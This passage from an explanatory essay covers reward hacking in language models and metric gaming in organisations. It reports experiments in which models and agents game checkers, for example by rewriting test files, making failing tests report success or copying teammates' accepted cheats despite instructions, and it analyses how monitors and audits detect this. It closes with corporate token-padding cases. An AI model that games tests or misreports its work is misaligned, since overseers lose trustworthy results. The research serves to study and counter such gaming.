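A second conjecture describes a "capability trap", a range of capability in which a more capable system leaves the developer worse off. Wang and Huang assume, rather than derive, the "sufficiently sharp" transition that this conjecture relies on. They compare the pattern to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while weak and defects once strong. But if the transition is only a kink, the first defections would be small, and a developer would have some chance of noticing them.

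### Do current models switch?

When the payoffs are explicit, some do, almost perfectly. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave models a choice between answering a question of their own, for a reward of 0.35, and paying a fee to discover a hidden danger to a partner. In the most controlled version, a script plays the partner, and paying the fee ensures that the team succeeds. The model then receives a share of the team's reward, and the numbers are such that helping pays only if

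share > 0.35 + fee.

Malenfant compared 405 decisions per model just below this boundary, 405 exactly on it and 405 just above it. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra helped 0 times just below, 11 times on the boundary and 404 times just above. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped 0% of the time just below, 69% on the boundary and 100% just above. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 15%, 100% and 100%. The rewards just below and just above the boundary differed by only 0.1.

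Two other models did not switch. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the decisions where helping reduced its reward, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Muse Spark 1.1 also helped more than half the time at every setting. In Wang and Huang's terms, these models behaved as if λ were low, and a system with a low λ may never reach a threshold.

The experiment tested whether a model would pay a fee to help, and refusing to help is not gaming. The model also had only two options, with stated payoffs. When GPT-5.6 Sol played the whole game with a real partner instead of the script, its rate of helping fell over a range of fees, from 99% at 0.15 to 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40.

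Evidence on gaming itself looks more gradual. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with a checker that had three loopholes, one of which let a program return an object that counts as equal to anything. By the end of training, the share of solutions that were gamed was 8% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% in one with 7 billion and 65% in one with 14 billion. The paper calls this a "threshold-like pattern", but the share rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, by about 18 percentage points per doubling between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and 17 points for the doubling to 14 billion.

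The 14-billion-parameter model also went through an intermediate stage in training, when solutions that passed the faulty checker and partly met the real requirements became more common before outright gaming took over. However, when Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes late in training, the model switched to the third, which then accounted for 85% to 91% of its gamed solutions.

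In the Countdown-Code number puzzles, a model's size did not determine whether it learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat, one of which had just 3 billion parameters. The researchers then trained the other models on about 15,600 example solutions, about 1.2% of which involved cheating, before applying reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, one model with 7 billion parameters and another with 8 billion reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%, while a Llama model with 8 billion stayed near zero.

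The examples seem to have worked partly by reducing the effort needed to start gaming. The 7-billion-parameter model nearly always rewrote the test file, a trick that appeared in the examples. The 3-billion-parameter model, which had seen no examples, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

Capability is a poor predictor of which released models game their tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and automatically recorded whether 12 models used them. Gemma 4 31B won 40% of its games without cheating and used a loophole in 9% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58% without cheating and used loopholes about as rarely, but GLM-5.1 won 57% without cheating and used them in 26% of trials. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming tasks, found no significant trend in gaming over time.

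*SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, although no model's gap was zero. Honest but incomplete work also contributes to this gap, so it may shrink simply because stronger models write better programs.

Task difficulty has a more consistent effect. When Roth and colleagues tested five models on three puzzles in a separate experiment, most cheated more as the puzzles got harder. The model of work and gaming predicts this. If a harder task halves the reward for work, so that the proxy is √e + 0.5g, gaming that needs no set-up begins at a budget of 1 instead of 4. The cheating rates rose gradually with difficulty rather than at a single point, but each rate was an average over ten games, which could hide abrupt changes.

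Ambiguity may have a similar effect. In *EvilGenie*, three commercial coding agents wrote the expected test answers directly into their programs on two to four of nine ambiguous problems, but on at most three of 145 clear ones.

Some of the newest models did not game at all in a test designed to tempt them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models programming tasks with a faulty test and told them not to change the test file. A model could cheat by editing the file anyway or by rewriting a correct solution to satisfy the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did neither in 240 attempts, at three levels of pressure, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of them. Other models did cheat. A capability threshold alone can't explain this difference, but the experiment doesn't show whether stronger pressure or an easier loophole would have changed the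 result. Zero cases in 240 is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would produce many gamed solutions in a system that handles millions of tasks.

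## Gaming that spreads through training runs and teams of agents

A gaming rate of one answer in a thousand may be tolerable in a finished model, but during training it may grow, because every gamed answer that passes the checker is rewarded, which makes similar answers more likely. Gaming can also spread through a team of AI agents that read one another's work and copy what has passed. In both cases it could take over quickly while capability and incentives stay the same, unlike a one-off switch of strategy at a capability threshold.

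### Steady growth that looks like an event

Suppose 0.1% of passing answers are gamed and the rest are correct. Suppose each training step also raises the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of gamed to correct answers, by 0.1. This multiplies the ratio by about 1.105 at every step.

| Step | Log-odds | Gamed share of passing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 23 | −4.6 | 1% |
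| 47 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 69 | 0 | 50% |
| 91 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 115 | 4.6 | 99% |

Gaming takes 47 steps to reach 10% of passing answers and 44 more to reach 90%. A developer who read 20 passing answers would have an 18% chance of finding a gamed one at step 23 and an 88% chance at step 47. Gaming would seem to have started suddenly between those steps, although its growth rate never changed.

The share rises steeply but without a jump, gaining at most 2.5 percentage points per step. Plotted as log-odds, the rise is a straight line. If the exploit were ten times rarer at the start, the same curve would come 23 steps later.

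The threshold here is a growth rate of zero, not a particular share of gaming. Gaming would die out if its log-odds fell by 0.01 a step, but it would reach 50% after about 690 steps if they rose by 0.01 a step. A tiny change in conditions could therefore decide whether gaming disappears or takes over almost entirely by the end of a long training run.

### Where the growth comes from

*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, by Moya, Thornley and Lin, derives the growth rate. It sorts answers into three groups: correct answers (G), wrong answers that pass (hacks, H) and rejected answers (N). Let *p* be the share of all answers that pass, and *q* the share of passing answers that are hacks.

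Training moves the model's parameters in the direction *g* that raises *p* fastest. Each group also has a direction of its own, s_G, s_H or s_N, which raises the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. As the parameters move along *g*, the log-probability of hacks grows at the rate s_H · g and that of correct answers at s_G · g, where the dot product measures how far two directions agree. The log-odds grow at the difference between the two rates:

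growth of log-odds = (s_H − s_G) · g.

Because the probabilities of the three groups always add up to 1,

g = p(1 − p) · [(s_G − s_N) + q(s_H − s_G)],

and substituting this into the first equation gives

growth of log-odds = p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|²].

The first term in the square brackets is *leakage*. It is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. Suppose rejected answers tend to be short, correct ones longer and hacks longest. Training then teaches the model to write longer answers, which favours hacks most. If hacks are instead shorter than correct answers, leakage is negative and works against hacks.

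The second term is *hack bias*. Hacks contribute to the direction of training in proportion to their share of the passing answers, so the more common they are, the more strongly training reinforces them. This term is never negative, and it creates the feedback. It is close to zero at a share of 0.1% and matters only once the exploit is fairly common, so a rare exploit needs positive leakage to get started.

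Change slows when nearly all answers pass, because it scales with the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that pass. The factor is 0.25 when half of them pass and about 0.01 when 99% do, so a takeover can stall before it is complete.

If leakage is negative, there can be a true tipping point. The hacked share grows only when

q > −leakage / |s_H − s_G|².

Moya and colleagues analyse the simplest case, a single prompt with three possible answers, one from each group, whose probabilities depend on three separate parameters. The square bracket then equals 2q − 1. Hacks become more likely relative to correct answers if they make up more than half of the passing answers, and less likely if they make up less than half. The checker rewards both kinds equally, so nothing in the reward pushes the model back towards correct answers once hacks are in the majority. This system has the feedback,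 threshold and persistence that Abrams and colleagues require of a tipping point.

In a real network the threshold can move during training. It can also lie outside the range from 0 to 1, in which case the share either always grows or always shrinks. The equation describes growth at a single moment, because the three directions change as the model learns. It also assumes a fixed set of prompts, a fixed checker that never rejects a correct answer, and exact, continuous training without the sampling noise and finite steps of real training.

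The paper's experiments suggest that the starting share of hacks matters a good deal. In small simulated decision problems where hacks began as 10% of passing answers, both correctness and reward improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Three starting points aren't enough to locate a threshold, however, and correctness might have fallen later in the run that began at 10%.

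The researchers also trained a 500-million-parameter language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint passed the check. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, 99.4% of its answers to test prompts passed the check and 2.2% were correct.

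### Why the checker's own record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to detect such a takeover from the training logs if it uses only the prompts, the answers, the checker's verdicts and quantities computed from them.

Suppose two training runs have the same random choices and the same verdicts from the checker, but every passing answer is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. The model receives the same rewards in both, so the logs are identical. An alarm based on the logs must go off in both runs or in neither. Its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate, however long the logs become.

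Even when developers know that some passing answers are hacks, no adjustment based on the logs alone is guaranteed to reduce hacks without harming correct work. If the correct answers and the hacks traded places, the logs would stay the same, but an adjustment that used to reduce hacks would now reduce correct answers. This also applies to the usual penalty on KL divergence, which limits how far the model moves but not in which direction.

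The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every pattern of right and wrong answers compatible with the checker's verdicts. Someone who knows the subject can dismiss most of these patterns by reading the answers. In the digit task, a quick look at the earlier digits would be enough to do this.

Audits supply this kind of knowledge. Moya and colleagues use them to push the model away from the hacks they uncover, after removing any part of the push that would change the pass rate. Since every passing answer is either correct or a hack, the push then adds to correct answers exactly what it takes from hacks. If the audits cover all hacks, the limit on the hacked share approaches

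D / (4λκ),

where D is the fastest rate at which the rewards push up the log-odds, λ is the strength of the correction and κ measures its effectiveness. With D = 0.1 and λκ = 0.5, for example, the limit is 5%.

In the digit task, this correction raised accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2% when the researchers audited every passing answer, and to 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. The audits in this experiment were always right, but in practice the auditor may make mistakes or miss the same errors as the checker.

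### Takeovers with a planted bias

Wang and colleagues could also tell when gaming began in the runs where they planted a bias in an AI judge. Their training environment, CHERRL, has two judges. One scores each answer against a written rubric to give a clean score, and the other adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds the planted feature. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the sum and tracked the two parts separately. The clean score also comes from an AI judge, but in a sample it differed from the researchers' own marks by an average of only 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

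They placed the onset of gaming at the step where two signals had both passed their thresholds: the gap between the total score and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs, took the most frequent result as the onset and reported the whole range. The tasks came from VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following exercises, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions.

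| Tasks | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

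In four of the six runs, the range is no wider than 14 steps. Steady growth can produce ranges this narrow, so a gradual onset can look like a distinct event. If the log-odds rise by 0.1 a step, a share takes nine steps to go from 15% to 30%, the lowest and highest thresholds the researchers used for the planted feature.

A HealthBench run allows a more direct check. The share of answers containing the rewarded words reached 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111, so the log-odds rose by 0.10 a step in both intervals, as in the invented example. This rate did not increase as the words became more common, as hack bias alone would predict. However, these are only three data points, and the equation applies only loosely because CHERRL's scores are not pass-or-fail and a good answer can also contain the words.

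The three-part format spread far more slowly. Its share took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and tripling the bonus made almost no difference. The format was probably hard for the model to write. When the researchers asked the model directly for each feature, it produced the words every time but the format in only 66% of attempts.

The last column of the table gives the odds ratio between the feature and good work over the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that good answers were more likely than poor ones to contain the feature. Within each set of tasks, the lower the ratio, the later the onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good answers also reinforces whatever comes with them, which resembles leakage. The evidence is thin, though, because there are only six runs and the ratio is unstable. For the three-part format, it was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the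 first 30.

In two further settings, polite closings on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench, the model never learned to game the judge, although the judge had the same kind of weakness as in the other runs. Both the clean score and the total developed normally. Wang and colleagues think these features were so rare in the two settings that the model would have needed much longer to discover them.

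When gaming did develop, it could leave the model worse than it was before training. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training on the clean score alone. After training with an added bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could date the onset from the logs without seeing the clean score or knowing the planted feature. The agent read answers from early and late in training, looked for a growing habit, measured how common it was at different steps and narrowed down the starting point. Its best version found gaming in all six runs, and its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the slow format run, though its estimate there still fell within the range. Simpler monitors, which read the model's reasoning at 16 fixed points in training, missed the gaming in three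 of the six runs.

This does not contradict the theorem about training records, because the agent also used its own idea of what a normal answer looks like. But all six runs contained gaming, so the test gives no false-alarm rate. The agent also had complete logs, so its results don't show whether anyone could forecast an onset, for example with a simulator. Relying mainly on the first and last checkpoints can be badly misleading. An agent that did this in an early trial dated the onset to step 631 instead of step 116.

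### What one accepted cheat does

Gaming can also spread between agents through the work they read, even when their parameters never change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed that test. Vaid instructed the agents not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete a task as specified. An agent that made the faulty test pass anyway was counted as cheating.

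In team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. Vaid varied how many accepted cheats the record contained.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The other OpenAI models Vaid tested and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

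Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone, but in 44% when it had the team's instructions and a record without any cheating. The instructions included the rule that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, and this sentence probably caused the higher rate. Single agents given the sentence and an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for those given an empty record without the sentence.

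Vaid considers two reasons for the copying. Agents may take the word "accepted" as permission, or they may simply learn from the record how to pass a test that they could not pass honestly. Both seem to matter. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the agents saw the same code. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

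The effect could outlast the problem that caused it. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. The effect came mostly from the text of the conversation, so starting a new conversation removed most of it.

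*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports similar copying with a different set-up. The researchers first trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters until it often added a configuration file that made failing tests report success. They then gave other models examples of its passing programs from other tasks. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used such a trick in 85% of its programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. In Vaid's results, by contrast, the OpenAI models copied the gaming and a newer Claude model refused, so knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to how easily it picks up gaming.

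### Spread through networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all using GPT-5.6 Luna, to see how far cheating would spread. Each agent worked on one problem over several rounds and saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest, correct code. On the first of two problems, 11% of the remaining agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later.

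The planted cheater can't have caused most of the initial 11%, because even if all six of its neighbours had copied it, they would have made up only 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose. Another experiment suggests that agents also cheat after seeing honest teammates fail. When the record showed six such failures on the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, although there was no cheat to copy, and none cheated when the record was empty.

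Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison probably overstates the effect of copying, because neighbours worked on the same problem and agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others.

The second problem suggests as much, since all 3,055 agents that worked on it followed the rule. These agents apparently came from four of the 12 networks, and Vaid counts an agent once for each round. They had roughly 70 opportunities to copy the planted cheater. If the chance of copying had been anywhere near 44%, at least one would almost certainly have done so. Vaid does not explain why the two problems differed.

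Warnings slowed the spread of cheating. In networks where the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12% cheated after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings. In a smaller experiment with one cheater and an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when it had no label.

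### Did the networks tip?

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic account of such cascades in 1978. In his threshold model, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 riot. In an almost identical crowd, where the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the riot ends with one rioter.

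Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, use a model of this kind for federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation takes part if the expected benefit exceeds its own threshold, and the benefit depends on how many others take part. The participation rate *x* then follows a rule of the form

x(next round) = F(x(this round)).

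A tipping point is a level of participation *x* that F leaves unchanged, but where any small disturbance grows until participation settles at a higher or lower stable level. If participation drops below the tipping point, it keeps falling to the lower level, which Kim and colleagues call a domino exit. If the slope of F is below 1 everywhere, F leaves only one level unchanged and there is no tipping point.

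This model allows a tipping point in participation but not in gaming, because each organisation is either honest or gaming from the start. The experiments don't show a tipping point. In simulations where 30% of participants gamed the metric, a fivefold increase in penalties raised true performance only from 0.316 to 0.340 on a scale from 0 to 1, and participation barely changed.

Kim and colleagues also trained an image classifier with 30 participants, of whom 30% ignored the five types of clothing that the public metric left out. Accuracy on the five types the metric covered rose from 86.8% to 97.2%, while accuracy on the other five fell from 89.8% to 86.2%. Some participants clearly gamed the metric at the expense of the goal, but there was no cascade.

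The same reasoning about slopes applies to Vaid's networks. Suppose a quarter of all agents are planted honest ones, and the others cheat with a probability of 44% if at least one of six randomly chosen neighbours has cheated and 2% otherwise. If 11% of the others cheat at first, the share of cheats among them rises to about 20%, 28% and 34% over three rounds and then levels off at 39%. Vaid measured 34% in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbours were also linked to one another. The close match is partly circular because both probabilities come from the same networks.

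In this calculation the share ends at 39% whether it starts at zero or at 90%, so there is no tipping point between a low and a high level of cheating. This is because of how the agents respond to the cheats they see. For a tipping point of the kind Granovetter described, one visible cheat should have little effect and several should have a large one. With the three models in Vaid's table, the first accepted cheat had most of the effect, and two more added little.

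There is still a threshold in how readily agents copy, but in the terms used earlier it produces a kink, not a jump. Each cheater has about 4.5 neighbours that are free to choose, so if nobody cheated spontaneously, cheating would die out whenever the chance of copying was below 22%. Just above that point it would survive at a low level, with about 6% of agents cheating at a 25% chance of copying.

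The measured rise in the networks, from 11% to 30% in three rounds, was therefore fast but looks gradual. Vaid's design could not have shown much more, because four rounds are too few to see where cheating would settle, and no experiment changed the conditions in small steps or removed the cheaters to see whether honest work returned.

Hu and colleagues come closer to a test of the threshold for spread. In their chains, each agent receives *k* passing programs from the agent before it, and only the first agent has learned to game through training. Let θ be the chance that an agent games when exactly one of its *k* examples is gamed, and *u* its chance of solving the task honestly when none is. If only a small share of programs is gamed, each link in the chain multiplies that share by about

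k · θ / u.

With five examples and θ = 10%, gaming dies out when agents solve 90% of tasks honestly (a factor of 0.56) but spreads when they solve only 40% (a factor of 1.25). Harder tasks could therefore push a team across the threshold even if the agents are no more willing to cheat, because there are fewer honest programs to dilute the gamed ones.

The results broadly fit this account. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the gaming as the chain went on. But on tasks that a model solved honestly in at most half of its attempts, gaming persisted in several chains after the original source had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trick of ending the test run early and reporting success became more common along the chain. Later agents also received more frequent and more persuasive comments justifying the trick.

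## Slow decline hidden by a gamed indicator

A reported figure can also fall in a single day because somebody checks it. Suppose the quality of a company's customer support starts at 100 and falls by 2 points a quarter. Staff keep the reported figure at 98 by gaming it, for example by marking unsolved complaints as solved. In quarter 12, auditors examine a sample of cases directly, and the company corrects the figure.

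| Quarter | True quality | Reported figure | Points added by gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| 4 | 92 | 98 | 6 |
| 8 | 84 | 98 | 14 |
| 11 | 78 | 98 | 20 |
| 12, before the audit | 76 | 98 | 22 |
| 12, after the audit | 76 | 76 | 0 |

The figure drops by 22 points in a quarter in which quality fell by only 2. Quality had already fallen by the other 20 points by the end of quarter 11, so a manager who looks for the cause in recent events, such as a new software system, is looking at the wrong period.

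The size of the drop depends on how long the company went without checking. If the company audited in quarters 4, 8 and 12, and gaming held the figure steady in between, the same decline would appear as drops of 6, 8 and 8 points. If it audited every quarter, the figure would fall along with quality.

Gaming also has to grow by 2 points a quarter to keep the figure flat. If staff can add at most 15 points, the figure starts to fall in quarter 9 and reaches 91 by quarter 12, even without an audit. The figure drops suddenly only if gaming can keep pace with the decline until somebody checks.

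If an audit finds quality at 76, quality may have declined slowly, fallen last month, or been 76 from the start. In the last case, the measure was distorted but nothing declined. The 2006 correction to England's ambulance figure, for example, did not show that ambulances had become slower. To tell a slow decline from the other two, an investigator needs an independent measure from earlier quarters, or old cases to regrade.

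Yang and colleagues' medical training run comes closer to the full pattern, because a second, stronger grader measured quality throughout. A laboratory that watched only the weaker grader, whose score climbed to 72%, and switched to the stronger one at the end would have seen the score drop by about 44 points. Quality had fallen by only about three points since its peak, and the rest of the drop came from the difference between the graders.

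### What limits gaming in models of competition

Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, offers a model of how the goal can slip while scores hold. It simulates competitions such as the one among scientists for publications. Each competitor has a level of effort and a way of working, which the model represents as an angle θ:

proxy = effort × cos θ

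goal = effort × cos(γ − θ).

The *goal angle* γ is the angle between the proxy direction and the goal direction. At θ = 0, all effort goes into the proxy, and at θ = γ, it all goes into the goal. The value of cos γ measures how informative the proxy is about the goal. If γ is 45°, effort aimed only at the proxy still does 71% as much for the goal as effort aimed at the goal. Such effort does nothing for the goal when γ is 90° and harms it when γ is larger.

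Under these formulas, a competitor's contribution to the goal can fall while its proxy score stays the same. Suppose γ is 45° and a competitor puts an effort of 10 entirely into the goal. Its proxy score is 7.1 and its contribution is 10. If it then gradually turns towards the proxy, and reduces its effort just enough to keep the score at 7.1, its contribution falls to 7.1 halfway through the turn and to 5 at the end.

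In Braganza's main simulations, gaming can arise without anyone deciding to do it. Competitors choose how hard to work but inherit their way of working. In each round, those whose proxy scores fall below a survival threshold risk elimination. A newcomer replaces each eliminated competitor and copies a randomly chosen winner's way of working, with a small random change. Practices that raise the proxy therefore spread, even among people who care about the goal. When competition is intense, some talented competitors who work mainly for the goal become discouraged and reduce their effort. Some losers contribute more to the goal than many winners do.

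Gaming eventually levels off in the model, at a point that depends on the goal angle and on how much people care about the goal for its own sake. A simplified calculation shows why caring matters. Suppose effort costs a competitor effort²/10, and the only benefit is the satisfaction of contributing to the goal, worth 1 per unit. The best effort is then 5 × cos(γ − θ), and the proxy score is

5 × cos θ × cos(γ − θ).

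The proxy score is highest at θ = γ/2, halfway between the two directions, because work for the goal earns less proxy score per hour but people put more hours into it. If each unit of proxy score also brings a reward of 1, the highest score moves to θ = γ/4. As the reward grows, the highest-scoring angle approaches zero, which is pure gaming. Selection by proxy score alone would therefore stop short of pure gaming as long as people care about the goal.

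Fiercer competition mainly makes the simulated system reach its final level of gaming sooner, whereas Campbell predicted that more reliance on an indicator would bring more corruption. In the model, performance on the goal declines and then levels off, so a sudden drop would need an outside cause, such as an audit. Braganza argues that the damage stays hidden as long as the proxy remains the main measure, and that quantities with little influence on who wins, such as the number of retracted papers, can serve as a check. The simulations use assumed values, and the goal angle of a real organisation would be very hard to measure.

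John, Caldwell, McCoy and Braganza (2024) extend the argument from organisations to brains and animals in *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails*. They argue that whenever a system rewards or selects by an imperfect proxy, the pressure tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. They call this *proxy failure* and stress that it is often only partial. One limit is that the system has to survive. A peacock's tail can't keep growing if the bird can no longer escape predators, and a company's internal targets can't drift indefinitely from what customers will pay for.

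### The contest over AI tokens

In *tokenmaxxing*, the best-known case of metric gaming in 2026, employees used as many AI tokens as possible to look productive. Cost seems to have been the main limit on this.

Meta's head of personnel had told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. An employee then built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models, which ranked the 250 heaviest users in a workforce of more than 85,000 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports total usage of more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for 281 billion, about 400 times the average per employee, and those tokens could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their counts. The leaderboard closed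 in April, two days after the news site The Information reported on it. Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked.

People disagree about whether token counts affected careers at Meta. The company says it has always judged employees by their contributions (Cornelißen, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*, 2026). But *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* (龙) reports that token use was one of hundreds of figures in Meta's performance system. Employees sued, alleging that the company had used such data in reviews and layoffs (ETtoday, *Meta員工告贏公司！AI Token不再列入績效考核*, 2026). In September, Meta told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact".

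Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Its Kirorank ranking scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) describes how some employees gave agents unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking. *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports similar padding with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents. Amazon told employees that token use would not count in their reviews, but several feared that managers were watching it anyway, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). The company had scrapped the ranking by mid-June, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon said the ranking had never been a formal or approved tool.

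Neither leaderboard was official, then, and both still encouraged padding. Employees responded to what they thought their managers might value.

### Did use fall, and did output change?

No public figures show a fall in AI use after the rankings closed, and at Meta the signs point to continued growth. In *Meta从“催着用AI”变“管着用AI”，扎克伯格承认犯错*, 张 gives a 30-day total of 60.2 trillion tokens from the leaderboard in April, followed by a rise to 73.7 trillion, but doesn't say whether the second figure dates from before or after the closure. In June, two months after the leaderboard closed, a memo to about 6,000 Meta employees still described exponential growth in AI use, with a projected cost of billions of dollars in 2026 for internal use alone, according to 机器之心's *员工骂高管、限token使用量、扎克伯格承认犯错* (2026).

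Token use apparently kept growing in September too, when Meta stopped counting it in performance reviews. Caijing's *Meta取消员工AI使用量与绩效挂钩机制* (2026) reports that, according to employees, new agent tools such as Hatch, which Meta was then testing, were still pushing consumption up.

The rankings may still have had an effect. An agent carrying out a long task can use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, so the total can rise even if padding disappears. Separating agent use from padding would take a comparison like the one at the Chinese medical-device company, where some branches switched to the lower quota before others and researchers could read the queries.

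There is even less evidence on useful output. Meta's September memo said that AI agents had helped with 93% of code changes, but that is another measure of adoption. People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates* reports that Amazon's retail division tracks whether AI use leads to measurable output, so the company may know more than it has made public.

Amazon views the metrics more favourably than the padding would suggest. In October it published a memo to its software engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) introduces in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo calls measures such as token use and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" because "they are disconnected from what matters". But it also says they correlate well with the outputs that matter, and that Amazon's leaders expect this to continue for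 some time. One reason it gives is that the teams that have embraced AI most are delivering more.

Both statements can be true, because a proxy can track the goal across most teams and still fail among the few with the highest scores, as in the example where one exploit in 1,000 answers left the overall correlation at 0.95. The memo's advice fits this, since it tells managers to look at the 90th percentile of AI adoption and check whether heavy use brings matching gains in delivery. But a correlation between teams doesn't show that AI use caused the gains, since strong teams may also be quicker to adopt new tools. And if the outputs Amazon compared included the number of code changes, the memo would partly be checking one flawed measure against another.

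Amazon has also adopted a measure it calls normalised deployments, which tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. This should be harder to inflate than a token count, although someone still has to decide which code is useful.

### A proxy that appears on the bill

Gaming hides a loss in the audit example, but token padding makes waste easier to see as the proxy rises, because every wasted token costs money. Uber used up its annual budget for two AI coding tools in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, with exceptions on request. *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, describes companies whose costs rose without a similar rise in productivity, but it relies on the impressions of consultants and executives rather than measurements. One consultant at Bain said that clients'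 token costs had been doubling almost every other month.

Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) argue in *TokenBudgeting* that the headlines exaggerated how common the practice was. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, spoke to more than 50 corporate customers of AI companies. Most of these customers had a hard cap on AI use, and at many of them most employees used far less than the cap allowed. Huang and her colleagues blame the cases at Meta and Uber on poor incentives and lax oversight that they did not find elsewhere.

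Spending data also suggest that very heavy use was rare. Among customers of the payments company Ramp, the median firm spent $136 per employee a year on AI, compared with about $7,300 at the 90th percentile and almost $90,000 at the 99th. A firm that spends as little as the median can't have much padded use.

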